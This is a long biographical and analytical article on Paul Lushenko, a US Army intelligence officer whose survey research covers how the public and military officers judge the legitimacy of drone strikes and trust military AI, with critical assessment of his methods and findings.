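# Paul Lushenko: US Army officer and scholar of drones and military AI

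## From West Point to special operations intelligence

Paul Lushenko is a US Army lieutenant colonel, intelligence officer and political scientist who studies what the public and soldiers think of drones and of artificial intelligence in war. He is chief strategist of Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF 401), the US military's counter-drone organisation, according to *Paul Lushenko*, a speaker biography from the Potomac Officers Club. Hunter, in *US Army officer's book explores legitimacy of drone warfare*, says this work matters to the debate on military AI because public support expands or limits what an elected government can do with a weapon, and because people's views of today's remotely piloted strikes will carry over to swarms and to weapons that need less human control. The prediction that these views will carry over is a reasonable guess.

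Lushenko served in the Army for about fourteen years before he began his research. The Army commissioned him from its academy at West Point in 2005, and from 2007 he deployed to Iraq and Afghanistan with both ordinary units and special operations forces. AFCEA, a professional association for people in military communications and intelligence, has the fullest record of these years. He directed intelligence operations for a battalion (several hundred soldiers), a combined task force (troops from more than one country) and a joint task force (more than one armed service).

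Lushenko graduated from Ranger School and served at every echelon of the 75th Ranger Regiment, which is separate from the school. Ranger School is a course in leading small units under exhaustion. It takes soldiers from across the Army, and graduates wear a tab. The regiment is a fighting unit that specialises in raids and seizing airfields. One interview calls Lushenko a "special forces veteran", a common mistake. In the US Army, "Special Forces" means the Green Berets, a separate organisation from the Rangers. "Special operations forces" is the wider term that covers both.

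From 2010 to 2012 Lushenko, by then a captain, studied at the Australian National University in Canberra on a Rotary scholarship. He earned two master's degrees, one in international relations and one in diplomacy, and won the prize for the highest dissertation mark.

Company-grade officers, the most senior of whom are captains, typically lead or advise units of up to a couple of hundred soldiers. Field-grade officers (majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels) command battalions and brigades or plan for larger headquarters, and the services send many of them back to school first. War colleges are military-run graduate schools that teach officers to think beyond the tactical level of war (battles) to the operational level (campaigns) and the strategic level (whether and why to fight). Lushenko finished first in his class at the Naval War College in 2016, earning his third master's degree,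 in defence and strategic studies. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes him less specifically as "an honor graduate".

In May 2017 the Ranger Regiment gathered its scattered intelligence staff into a single battalion on a trial basis, and Lushenko served as its operations officer, responsible for planning its training and missions. The battalion became permanent in June 2020, according to the U.S. Army's *The 75th Ranger Regiment announces the permanent activation* (2020). Its commander, executive officer and operations officer all deployed as senior intelligence officers of a joint special operations task force, and Lushenko held that job in Afghanistan as his last operational post. According to The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, his work there included shaping the coalition's strategy against the Islamic State. By 2019 he was executive officer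 in the office of Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the Army's senior intelligence officer, a role that helps manage a senior leader's work. He then earned a doctorate at Cornell University.

The number of Lushenko's combat deployments is uncertain. His George Washington University faculty profile, *Dr. Paul Lushenko*, gives ten, while the Middle East Institute says only "multiple times" and AFCEA gives no total. Ten is plausible, since special operations units often rotate through short tours, but that profile is the only source for it. The notes to *The Drone Threat Is Already Here*, a 2026 episode of the podcast At the Water's Edge, credit him with "nearly two decades of experience supporting special operations", which is accurate only if his years at Cornell and on the Army War College faculty are included. The biographies may also understate his earlier intelligence experience. *The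 High Value of Targeting* (Hardy and Lushenko 2012) mentions in a note that Captain Lushenko had already been the intelligence chief of a joint special operations task force on several tours, so the senior post in Afghanistan was probably a return to familiar work.

### From a first report to a strike

An intelligence officer in such a task force tells the commander who somebody is, where that person is, how sure the analysts are, and what is likely to follow from a raid or a strike. The officer does not fly the aircraft or give the order to fire. Special operations forces organise this work as a six-step loop of find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse and disseminate, which soldiers shorten to F3EAD.

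Suppose the target is a courier who carries messages for an insurgent group. To find the courier, analysts combine informants' reports, intercepted communications and aerial images. One source is rarely enough, because people in these networks hide well. Once the analysts have a lead, they use surveillance to follow the courier from place to place, logging each stop and each person met. The military calls the result a pattern of life. Analysts use it to forecast reasonably well where the courier will be at a given hour and to map everyone the courier deals with. According to Hardy and Lushenko, US forces reached Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in 2006 after extensive work of this kind on his most trusted couriers.

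Fixing a target means establishing that the person is at a particular place now. The commander then has to decide whether to act, and the Rangers' intelligence battalion trained its analysts to present that decision as something close to a yes-or-no question. They had to put a probability on the target's location, judge the target's value to the enemy and to their own side, estimate the risk to the troops, and anticipate the effect on America's standing abroad. Analysts could argue for or against lethal force. The commander also has to consider what else needs the same helicopters, surveillance aircraft and medical teams that night, and Hardy and Lushenko write that some targets aren't worth the effort.

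If the answer is yes, forces capture or kill the target in a raid, or kill them with an air strike. A raid is the riskiest option for the soldiers, but they can bring back prisoners, phones and papers. Exploiting and analysing that material is often the main effort of the loop, because it points to the next target. Analysts also listen for what Hardy and Lushenko call "reflections", the burst of calls and messages inside a network after an attack, which shows who reports to whom. They pass on what they learn, and the search starts again.

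The Australian Army Research Centre distinguishes planned targets from targets of opportunity, which appear unexpectedly and require what soldiers call dynamic targeting. The same questions apply to these targets, but there is much less time to answer them.

In this loop, drones can watch a house or a car for hours during the find and fix steps, fire the missile, and stay overhead afterwards to see who arrives. In one exercise, the Rangers' intelligence soldiers parachuted in with a Puma, a light surveillance drone, and had it flying ten minutes after landing so that the commander on the ground could see the terrain and the enemy on video. It was harder to get everyone to understand the video in the same way. The mission commander, the drone's operators and the analysts studying the footage often sat in different places, and the analysts missed context that the commander had. The battalion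 therefore put two analysts with a portable system next to the commander.

The battalion also experimented with machine learning to suggest links between captured devices, their users and the users' contacts, though people still chose the targets. Lushenko credited the experiments with saving time and labour and with leading to operations against financiers and couriers, but he gave no figures.

### Early writing on targeting and regional order

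Lushenko published about this work while still doing it. In *Partnership ‘Till it Hurts*, Lushenko (2010) described how special operations and conventional forces needed each other but got on badly because of rivalry, clashing personalities and secrecy. He proposed the fusion cell, a team in which both sides pool their intelligence and coordinate how they use it.

He wrote the more ambitious and combative 2012 article in Canberra with John Hardy of the university's Strategic and Defence Studies Centre. It defends high-value targeting, which means capturing or killing the people a clandestine network depends on. It mainly disputes *The ABCs of HVT* (Frankel, 2011), which compared 20 such campaigns since the Second World War and concluded that they removed scores of fighters but did not always bring strategic success.

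Hardy and Lushenko reply that Frankel is holding a tactic to the standard of a strategy. A raid cannot win a war, they argue, so it should be judged by whether it helps the campaign it belongs to. They also reject the idea that losing individuals does little harm to a network without a clear chain of command. Such a network still depends on trust and personal ties, so a courier or a bomb-maker may be harder to replace than an officer in a formal hierarchy.

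They use this to build a model with three ways of attacking a network. Pressure means frequent raids that force mistakes and slow communication. Leverage means going after the people and equipment that make attacks possible, such as financiers and explosives. Desynchronising means removing visible leaders so that the cells lose direction. Their best illustration of leverage is the Palestinian group Hamas between 2002 and 2005, when Israel was killing and arresting its skilled operatives. The number of attacks rose, but they became much less lethal.

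Hardy and Lushenko's criticism of Frankel's comparison is fair, since the 20 campaigns range from conventional war to domestic policing, but they do not test their own model. They rely on Lushenko's operational experience, which outsiders cannot check, and on two 2012 statistical studies, by Patrick Johnston and Bryan Price, that found a positive correlation between removing leaders and success against insurgents or the end of terrorist groups.

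Later evidence is less favourable to leadership targeting. An analysis in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, covers nearly 1,300 cases across 290 organisations from 1970 to 2016. Targeting neither made a group more likely to collapse nor shortened its life. It also did not reduce the frequency of attacks, and in some cases it helped the group recruit. The effect varied with a group's size, age and type.

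Hardy and Lushenko could answer that a group's survival is a strategic outcome and therefore the wrong measure. That would address only half of the finding. The other half concerns the frequency of attacks, which is close to the enemy's capacity for offensive action, and under their own model, commanders should watch that capacity. But counting attacks cannot test the possibility raised by the Hamas case, that targeting leaves a group attacking as often but killing fewer people.

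In the article, Hardy and Lushenko list six considerations for a commander: the target's usefulness, the available assets, the tempo of operations, and the performance, effectiveness and efficiency of the mission. They leave out civilian harm, although their first footnote cites two reports on night raids and their effect on Afghans. This omission looks more important in light of Lushenko's later career. They mostly treat public opposition as a misunderstanding to correct, or as a political sensitivity that makes a small raid preferable to a large operation. They hardly discuss drones, which appear as one of the things critics complain about.

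Military service gave Lushenko close knowledge of how a strike comes about and an early stake in the argument over whether strikes work, but it did not lead directly to the research question. The later surveys focus on legitimacy, which the 2012 article had treated as a side issue. Legitimacy here means the public's belief that a strike is rightful or appropriate conduct, as distinct from whether it is lawful.

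Part of the change probably came from his other early interest, regional order, which concerns how states in a region develop rules and alliances that keep the peace among them. He had studied international relations and diplomacy in Canberra. He wrote in 2014 about the US Army's part in the American turn towards Asia, and lectured as an adjunct at Charles Sturt University in Australia. He also kept writing about irregular warfare, including a 2016 article with Anthony Williams on targeting the Islamic State.

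*Drones and Global Order* (2022), the first drone book, which Lushenko co-edited, combines the two interests. He discussed it on a podcast of the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, answering questions about how armed drones affect law, morality, the balance of power and a state's reputation. The West Point Association of Graduates' *LTC Lushenko ’05 to Release “Drones and Global Order”* (2021) lists earlier research on the spread of drones, their effectiveness, and their legal and moral effects. In that grouping, the 2012 article belongs with the research on effectiveness. The book instead examines how drone warfare affects the legitimacy of the order among states, including those that have no part in the fighting.

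## Doctoral work at Cornell and surveys of the public

Lushenko earned his doctorate in international relations at Cornell as a Goodpaster Scholar, under an Army programme that sends officers to civilian universities for doctoral study. He was running his own surveys by March 2021, was still a doctoral candidate in April 2022 and had finished by 2023. The *2023 dissertation list*, a register of new doctorates, gives his dissertation's title as *Drone Warfare and Public Perceptions of Legitimacy*. While still a student, he became deputy director of the Tech Policy Institute in Cornell's Brooks School of Public Policy, where social scientists study new technologies, largely with quantitative methods.

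At Cornell he wrote most often with Sarah Kreps and Shyam Raman. Kreps, a professor of government, had been publishing surveys of American attitudes to drones since 2014. She and Lushenko wrote articles in 2021 about counterterrorism after the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and later worked together on surveys about drones and AI. Raman was a doctoral student in policy analysis and management. The three argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2022 for tighter limits on whom drones may target. Lushenko and Raman's 2024 book grew out of their meeting at Cornell, according to Hunter's article in C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site. By then Raman was teaching at Williams College.

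During these years Lushenko also edited *Drones and Global Order* with William Maley and Srinjoy Bose. His author biography at Small Wars Journal describes it as the first systematic book on its subject, though contributors usually write these biographies themselves. In one chapter, Daniel Brunstetter and Amélie Férey describe an "imperial slide", in which a country starts by helping another government protect its territory and ends by overriding that government's wishes. Lushenko thinks this happened in Pakistan. President Pervez Musharraf may have welcomed American strikes in 2004 but later withdrew consent, and the Obama administration expanded the strikes. Lushenko took this concern about sovereignty into account when designing his surveys.

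### Measuring legitimacy

In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a short scenario that differ in a few details and, as in a drug trial, assign each person one version at random. The groups should therefore be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a gap between their average answers points to the details that differed. By contrast, if an ordinary poll shows that people who like the United Nations dislike drone strikes, either opinion could be causing the other, or something else could be causing both.

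Lushenko's scenarios mostly involve fictional countries, because respondents who read about the United States might repeat what they already think of American strikes. This makes the scenarios somewhat less realistic, since people normally hear about a strike from the news, along with the arguments of politicians they like or dislike.

Lushenko measures legitimacy by asking people to rate a strike from 1 to 10. In *Drone Strike* (Lushenko 2023), he addresses the objection that this is circular because it treats a strike as legitimate if people think it is. He answers that the belief has consequences, since the public tends not to dispute policies it considers appropriate. That is a good reason to measure the belief, but it gives no reason to think that a highly rated strike is right.

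Lushenko also concedes that researchers assume public opinion can shape leaders' use of drones but have never proved it. In separate work on American presidents, he argues that presidents and public opinion influence each other. The surveys can measure what the public thinks of a strike, but their practical importance depends on that unproved assumption.

### A first test with 555 Americans

Scholars usually judge the morality of drone strikes by one of three standards: whether the attacker's soldiers show courage by sharing the danger, whether the strike keeps those soldiers safe, or whether it spares civilians. Lushenko suspected that ordinary people combine these standards, and that how they do so depends on why a country uses drones and who oversees the strikes.

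To find out, Lushenko (2022), in *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, recruited 555 Americans in March 2021 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Everyone read that Country A had killed a terrorist who was planning to attack it, and that one civilian had died in the strike. Four groups also learned whether Country A used drones tactically, as a battlefield tool, or strategically, as a pillar of its national security policy. (Lushenko applies these words to a drone's purpose, which differs slightly from the levels of war.) They also learned whether Country A let its allies approve strikes, which he calls multilateral constraint, or consulted no one, which he calls unilateral constraint. A fifth group, the control, learned none of this.

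The four groups gave an average rating of 6.2. The tactical strike with allied approval rated highest, nearly a point above strikes without it. The strategic strike with allied approval scored about as low as the strikes without it.

Respondents then explained their ratings in their own words. On average, only eight people in each group mentioned soldiers' courage, although critics often condemn drones as a riskless or unheroic way to fight. Most wrote about protecting soldiers or civilians, or combined several standards. People who read about a tactical, unilateral strike mixed the standards most and took about two minutes longer to finish the survey, which Lushenko interprets as a sign of confusion. He sorted the answers himself, in two passes, so the categories depend on one person's judgement.

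Respondents' attitudes toward the use of force abroad mattered more than anything in the scenarios. Those who supported it rated strikes well over a point higher than those who did not. Lushenko couldn't assign these attitudes at random, so the difference may partly reflect other traits. Even so, its size suggests that better oversight can persuade only a limited number of people.

Lushenko overreaches on the question of blame. People who read about the tactical strike with allied approval held Country A about as responsible for the civilian's death as the control group did, and he concludes that the public can absolve such a country of moral culpability. But the control group had also read about the death and rated Country A's responsibility, so a matching score doesn't show that people absolved it. The groups were also small, at about 111 people each. If individual ratings typically fall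 two and a half points from the average, two group averages must differ by roughly two-thirds of a point before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Lushenko acknowledges that the sample was also younger, better educated and whiter than the country. A bigger problem is that his two descriptions of drone use differed in several ways. The country described as using drones strategically had the most drones in the world, had bases across the globe and preferred strikes to raids. Respondents may have disliked a domineering superpower more than they disliked strategic strikes.

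### Comparing the French and the Americans

Lushenko wanted to know why French strikes in Africa seemed to attract less criticism than American ones in the same region, so he, Raman and Kreps surveyed 1,800 people in France and the United States. Hanchett (2022) reports in *International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare*, Cornell's own account of the work, that approval from an organisation such as the UN raised support for strikes and their perceived legitimacy in both countries. French respondents thought less of unilateral strikes by any country, including their own, while Americans were more forgiving when the United States acted alone.

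Hanchett writes that France submits its strikes to the UN for approval, but Lushenko's article describes France only consulting a UN-authorised peacekeeping mission in Mali. Respondents who read about UN approval were therefore probably judging stricter oversight than France accepted.

The most ambitious survey is the basis of *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare* (2024), which Lushenko wrote with Raman. It had 1,823 respondents, 914 of them American and 909 French. Besides tactical or strategic use and unilateral or multilateral constraint, it varied whether the strike killed a civilian. Three features with two values each make eight scenarios (2 × 2 × 2), and a control made nine groups of about 200 people, half from each country. Lushenko and Kreps summarised the results in *What makes a drone strike “legitimate” in the eyes of the public?*, which Brookings, a Washington think tank, published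 in May 2022. They gave names to the four combinations of use and constraint:

| Pattern | Use | Constraint | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-the-horizon | Strategic | Unilateral | US strikes in Pakistan |
| Aerial occupation | Strategic | Multilateral | US strikes in Libya |
| Predatory | Tactical | Unilateral | Ethiopia's civil conflict |
| Juridical | Tactical | Multilateral | French strikes in Mali |

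Americans found strategic strikes the most legitimate. Whether other countries had a say mattered to them only when a civilian died, and then they preferred multilateral constraint. Lushenko and Kreps infer that Americans want other countries' cover when a strike goes wrong. French respondents gave their highest ratings to tactical strikes under multilateral constraint, whether or not a civilian died. Each public thus tended to favour its own country's way of using drones, even though the scenarios named only Country X and Country Y.

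Lushenko and Kreps also tried to explain these preferences with causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular belief. They attribute about 20 per cent of French perceptions of legitimacy to the belief that military force has a role in international affairs. Sensitivity to civilian casualties and the belief that great powers are responsible for global security each account for about 7.5 per cent. Americans emphasised international law, which surprised the researchers because cross-border strikes tend to breach sovereignty. The percentages deserve less confidence than the ratings because the researchers randomised the strikes but not the beliefs, so anything that influences both a belief and a rating can distort the estimate.

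The American results also conflict with those from 2021. Americans preferred tactical strikes in the 2021 survey, where every scenario included a civilian death, but strategic strikes in the later one. This may be because the two surveys described strategic use differently. Approval by other countries helped in all three surveys, at least for some kinds of strike, so that finding is more robust than any of Lushenko's findings on tactical and strategic use.

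### Chapa's objections

In a 2025 review of the book, also titled *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare*, the philosopher and US Air Force pilot Joseph Chapa argues that Lushenko and Raman do not adequately define either "legitimate" or "drone warfare".

They define drone warfare by the attributes of strikes. A tactical strike is hasty, supports ground forces and takes place in a declared theatre of war. A strategic strike is deliberate, serves broader aims and takes place outside one. Chapa points to the American drone strike on the al-Qaeda leader Faruq al-Qatari in Afghanistan in 2016, which fits neither category because it was deliberate but took place inside a declared theatre. He estimates that about a third of strikes in Afghanistan between 2015 and 2020 fit neither. That estimate is shaky because it comes from the 90 strikes whose purpose journalists could establish, and they couldn't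 establish it for the vast majority. But one clear case is enough to support his objection, and the al-Qatari strike is clear.

The definition also covers strikes by other aircraft, because it doesn't require a drone. Piloted F-16s killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi in 2006, and Chapa notes that his death can count as drone warfare under the book's criteria. Chapa admits that adding the word "drone" would solve this. The gap in the categories would be harder to fix.

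Chapa's second complaint is about the question respondents answered. The instructions defined legitimacy as how right or wrong respondents perceived the strike to be, and the question then asked how legitimate the strike was. Chapa objects that the term legitimacy normally applies to institutions and processes, not to acts, which are right or wrong. Someone might accept a state's right to use drones and still condemn a particular strike. Respondents read a lot about Country X's general practices before judging one strike, so some may have rated the practices instead.

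The results can show whether people find a strike rightful, which is what Lushenko usually means by legitimacy, but Chapa is right that they can't show whether people accept drone programmes as institutions. Telling respondents which meaning to use probably helped them more than it confused them.

Respondents also knew almost nothing about the target except that he was a terrorist, so they could not weigh the harm of the strike against the harm it prevented. The 2021 survey had at least mentioned a planned attack. The description of strategic use included the phrase "even if doing so erodes the sovereignty of other states", which Chapa considers a signal that the strike is wrong. The phrase is leading, but it can't explain why Americans rated strategic strikes highest, since they might have rated them even higher without it. It could explain part of the French preference for tactical strikes.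 Still, both publics read the same description and reacted differently.

Chapa calls the French-American comparison the book's strongest contribution. He thinks it may reflect different views of multilateral constraint that matter far beyond drones.

He also asks "compared to what?" The control group read about a drone strike too, so the survey can't separate attitudes to drones from attitudes to air strikes in general. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany for *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes* (2025), which comes closer to an answer. In all three countries people preferred drone strikes to traditional military operations, though support fell when the question raised ethical and moral concerns. Reminding them that drones reduce the risk to soldiers made no significant difference. But "traditional military operations" is a broad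 category, so this comparison doesn't separate attitudes to drones from attitudes to piloted aircraft either. All the strikes in these surveys were unilateral, so the surveys cannot test Lushenko and Raman's finding about constraint.

Chapa's harshest criticism is about a calculation outside the survey, and he is right. Lushenko and Raman use a simulation to estimate that stricter American targeting rules saved 284 civilian lives in Pakistan. They then assume that each civilian death creates 20 terrorists, and conclude that the rules kept up to 6,000 people from being radicalised. The figure of 20 comes from a military PowerPoint slide about insurgents in Afghanistan, with no explanation of how it was calculated. A scholar had reproduced the slide to make a different point, and Lushenko and Raman cite that scholar's article as research supporting the ratio.

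Their work on the timing of those rules is much better. Interviews with former officials, including former CIA director John Brennan, helped them show that the rules took effect in 2011, two years before President Obama announced them. Chapa considers this a major contribution. The earlier date also corrects Lushenko's 2022 article, which dated the policy and the fall in civilian deaths to 2013.

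Lushenko had already explained his use of "legitimacy" in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a 2024 podcast with the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke. He said that he had mostly studied moral rather than legal legitimacy, and that a survey of Army chaplains had shown him that the two can differ widely. This explains the wording that Chapa dislikes but does not address Chapa's view that legitimacy belongs primarily to institutions.

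### From drones to AI

On the same podcast Lushenko said that people often ask him how drones differ from jets, bombers or artillery. He cited Neil Renic, a scholar of military ethics, who argues that drones can leave the enemy so unable to fight back that killing becomes morally problematic. Renic's argument is about ethics and doesn't establish that the public sees a difference. Lushenko then turned to AI, which he thinks magnifies existing worries about telling soldiers from civilians and about who is responsible for mistakes. He wanted to study it as he had studied drones, by breaking it into attributes and testing how each one changes people's attitudes.

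He had already worked on one such study of the general public, with Kreps, Julie George and Adi Rao. *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”* (2023) proposed that people may be more willing to use AI than to trust it. The researchers began with a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a scenario at once and estimates the effect of each. The scenarios covered armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. They then ran a second experiment to identify the beliefs that lead people to use a technology they distrust. *Beyond the machine*, a later article on public trust in AI, cites the study as evidence that people may adopt AI despite limited or ambivalent trust.

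The study appeared in July 2023, early in the era of popular chatbots, and is best read as a record of that time. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) present much newer and broader evidence in *Beyond Killer Robots*. In January 2026 they surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. These ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. People preferred non-lethal uses and rated the fully autonomous lethal system lowest in every country. But its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

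People who saw AI as good for society were the most supportive. Each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI, compared with 0.17 for hawkishness. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may not want their own military to go without AI because they consider it dangerous. This resembles the trust paradox, since people again back a technology that worries them, but it doesn't confirm the paradox because the survey asked whether each use was appropriate, not whether people trusted it.

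The comparison with Lushenko's drone research also raises doubts about Hunter's prediction in C4ISRNET that attitudes to today's drone strikes will carry over to more autonomous weapons. Some attitudes do seem to carry over, since support for military force predicted approval in both the 2021 drone survey and the 2026 AI survey. But in 2026 it was a much weaker predictor than people's opinions of AI in general, many of which they form in civilian life.

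## The Army War College and surveys of military personnel

Lushenko joined the faculty of the US Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, in 2023, probably for the academic year that began that summer. The author's note to his *Drone Strike* lists only his Cornell post in May 2023, and another article lists the War College post that November. He became an assistant professor and director of special operations in the Department of Military Strategy, Planning, and Operations. He was still in that department in May 2025, when he co-wrote *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues 2025).

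In one classroom exercise, he and his colleagues split students into three groups. One planned without AI, one used it to check for anything they had missed, and one had it write a policy from the start. He concluded that officers need enough expertise of their own to notice when AI's output is nonsense, and that they should learn to plan without it first.

The post also put him among people survey researchers rarely reach. The military picks its future generals and admirals from war college students, and these officers will have a say in which AI systems it buys and how it uses them. Little was known about their views on AI. In 2017 Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald had found that the troops who call in air support trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire, but their study didn't cover AI. In October 2023 Lushenko ran two experiments on AI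 with officers at the Army War College and at the Naval War College in Rhode Island, where he had once been a student.

### What officers want from AI

The more detailed of the two is a conjoint experiment, which Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, published more than two years later. Each officer read nine short scenarios about a large war in which US Army forces adopt a new AI-enabled technology against a peer adversary. Nine features changed at random from one scenario to the next:

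- where the technology operated (on the ground, in the air or in space)
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
- its precision
- its autonomy
- the number of civilians killed
- the number of soldiers saved
- its contribution to the mission
- who regulated it, if anyone
- which other country had adopted it

After each scenario, the officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so a 3 became 0.5.

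Because the features varied independently, the gap between the average ratings for maximum and moderate precision shows the effect of precision alone. This gap is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE: the average change in the answer when one feature switches from its baseline level to another. These were the main ones:

| Feature | Baseline | Change on 0–1 scale | Change on 1–5 scale |
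|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| International regulation | No regulation | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| Intelligence collection | Strikes | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared by human and machine | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Most civilian deaths | 0–2 civilian deaths | −0.31 | −1.24 |

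The original scale runs from 1 to 5, a range of four points, so an effect of 0.11 equals 0.44 of a point. The average trust rating was about 3.4 for moderate precision and about 3.8 for maximum precision. Lushenko calls these effects changes in the probability of trust, but they are changes in the average rating, so an effect of 0.11 doesn't mean that another 11 per cent of officers came to trust the technology.

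Officers' trust in the technology did not clearly differ according to whether an adversary, an ally or a partner had also adopted it, although Lushenko had expected them to trust AI more if China or Russia had it too. A few officers wrote that Chinese adoption made them less confident, and one pointed out that China might also have developed ways to counter the technology.

The 2026 article doesn't give the number of respondents, but Lushenko reported in January 2024 that nearly 100 officers had supplied over 800 ratings. He did so in an account of the survey for the Modern War Institute that Brookings also published, as *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024). He called the officers a convenience sample, representative of neither the US military nor the Army and Navy. The sample is large enough for the main effects. The averages are accurate to within about 0.03 or 0.04, and when Lushenko repeated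 a scenario at the end of the survey, the answers agreed 87 per cent of the time. But comparisons between kinds of officer depend on the number of officers rather than the number of ratings, and fewer than 100 is a small sample for that purpose. Lushenko reports, for example, that officers who favour congressional approval of military AI trust it more, but that result passes only a loose test of significance.

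Two of his conclusions go further than his data support. He emphasises international regulation, but scenarios with international rules averaged 0.67 and those with American rules 0.66, so the officers wanted the technology regulated but had no real preference about who did it. He also describes them as sceptical of AI, but their answers look more like cautious trust. Even fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, or about 3.4 out of 5, and the only average he reports that falls below the midpoint is for the most civilian deaths.

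It is also unclear what the officers meant by trust. Lushenko defines it as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and distinguishes it from legitimacy, which concerns rightful conduct. But civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, and a system can kill many civilians while working exactly as designed. One officer would accept civilian casualties if the technology "saves at least as many US soldiers", which is a moral judgement that has little to do with reliability. Some of the officers were probably rating whether they approved of the technology.

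### Battlefield or war room?

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, and the article appeared in a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war. Nobody in the scenario makes such a decision, because the war has already begun and the AI is helping Army forces strike targets, gather intelligence or relay messages. In his 2024 account of the same survey, Lushenko wrote about trusting machines "on the battlefield".

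He argues that the attitudes apply at every level of war. Senior officers have to connect battles to campaigns and campaigns to national aims, so they may judge AI by the same standards at each level. He also cites a study by Marina Miron and colleagues, in which senior British officers used similar factors to judge AI for tactical, operational and strategic decisions. Both points make it plausible that officers care about precision and human control at every level. They don't show that the effects would be the same size, or that a general would weigh a forecast of enemy intentions the way a battalion commander weighs a targeting system.

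Lushenko's other October experiment is evidence against him here, because trust changed with the level of decision-making. The 2026 article itself cites research showing that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and in the war room. Lushenko suggests that doubters could repeat the survey with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. Until someone does, the survey is best read as a study of battlefield AI.

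He admits other limits. Some random combinations were odd, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. A questionnaire can't reproduce the fear and lack of sleep of a real crisis, and a single survey can't show how attitudes change as AI improves. This last limit matters more every year, because many officers who answered in 2023 were imagining a kind of system that their successors have used. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite reports that the US military used an AI system called Maven extensively in its war against Iran, and that it got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

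### Minotaurs, and support without trust

Discussions of human-machine teaming often use the image of a centaur, popularised by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, in which a human head directs a mechanical body. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, predict the reverse, "minotaur warfare", in which AI directs human fighters. According to Monash University's *Cyborg soldiers of the future*, this is because AI is better at the mental work of war than robots are at replacing the human body. AI may be able to plan a patrol long before a robot can climb the stairs and search the house.

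Sparrow, a professor at Monash, does not recommend this. On the 2024 podcast by Lushenko and colleagues, he imagined a soldier at a checkpoint explaining that a computer had told him to stand there. He doubted that the explanation would win over an occupied population.

Lushenko and Sparrow turned the idea into a typology of four types of warfare, based on whether AI helps with tactical or strategic decisions and whether a human or a machine has oversight. In centaur warfare, humans oversee tactical decisions made with AI's help. In minotaur warfare, machines oversee the tactical decisions. In mosaic warfare, humans oversee AI that helps them make strategy. In singleton warfare, also called the "AI-general" type, the machine directs the strategy.

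Lushenko tested the four types on war college officers in his other October 2023 experiment. Each officer read about one type or, in the baseline group, about an AI-enhanced technology with no level or oversight specified, then rated their trust in it and support for it from 1 to 5. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lushenko (2023) reports that trust was 18.8 per cent lower for singleton warfare than in the baseline group and 10.5 per cent lower for mosaic warfare, so strategic uses lowered trust even when humans stayed in charge. Support was highest for minotaur warfare, and significantly higher than trust in it.

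This is the basis of Lushenko's claim that officers support capabilities they don't trust. On the podcast he attributed this to military culture. Senior leaders keep saying that AI will change war and that the United States must have it to stay ahead, he said, and officers learn to go along. His explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured only the gap between two ratings and didn't test what caused it.

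The gap may not be a problem either. An officer can sensibly want the Army to adopt a system, and to test it hard and watch it closely because the officer doesn't trust it yet. One participant in the conjoint experiment wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that AI was a big part of the future. The article doesn't give a sample size. If about 100 officers took part, as in the conjoint experiment, each of the five groups had only about 20 people.

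Lushenko then asks whether officers might support giving tactical AI control of nuclear weapons. He concedes that this may seem outlandish, and it is, because the experiment varied only the level of decision-making and the type of oversight.

In November 2023 Lushenko repeated the conjoint experiment with nearly 500 members of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares university students to become officers. These cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission. This is worrying because lower accuracy in the survey meant more mistaken targets, and the cadets will soon command platoons.

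In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and Sparrow applied the typology to cadets and did not find the gap between support and trust that officers had shown. On the podcast, Lushenko said cadets "can be trained" to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they trust AI in strategic decisions, but similar ratings don't show that training produced them.

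Cadets grew up with computers, but they also have less education and less authority than officers, and usually no combat experience. The surveys can't be used to tell which of these explains the difference between the two groups' answers. Sparrow also warned against deferring to the young on this subject. He said that people who grow up with a technology may understand it better, or may have stopped noticing what they lose by using it.

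### What chaplains think of drone strikes

In February 2024 Lushenko returned to the subject of drones with Keith Carter of the Naval War College in *Chaplains and the legitimacy of drone warfare*, a survey of 283 chaplains. Army regulations make chaplains advisers to commanders on the morality of force, although the political scientist Ron Hassner has found no evidence that they have restrained its use.

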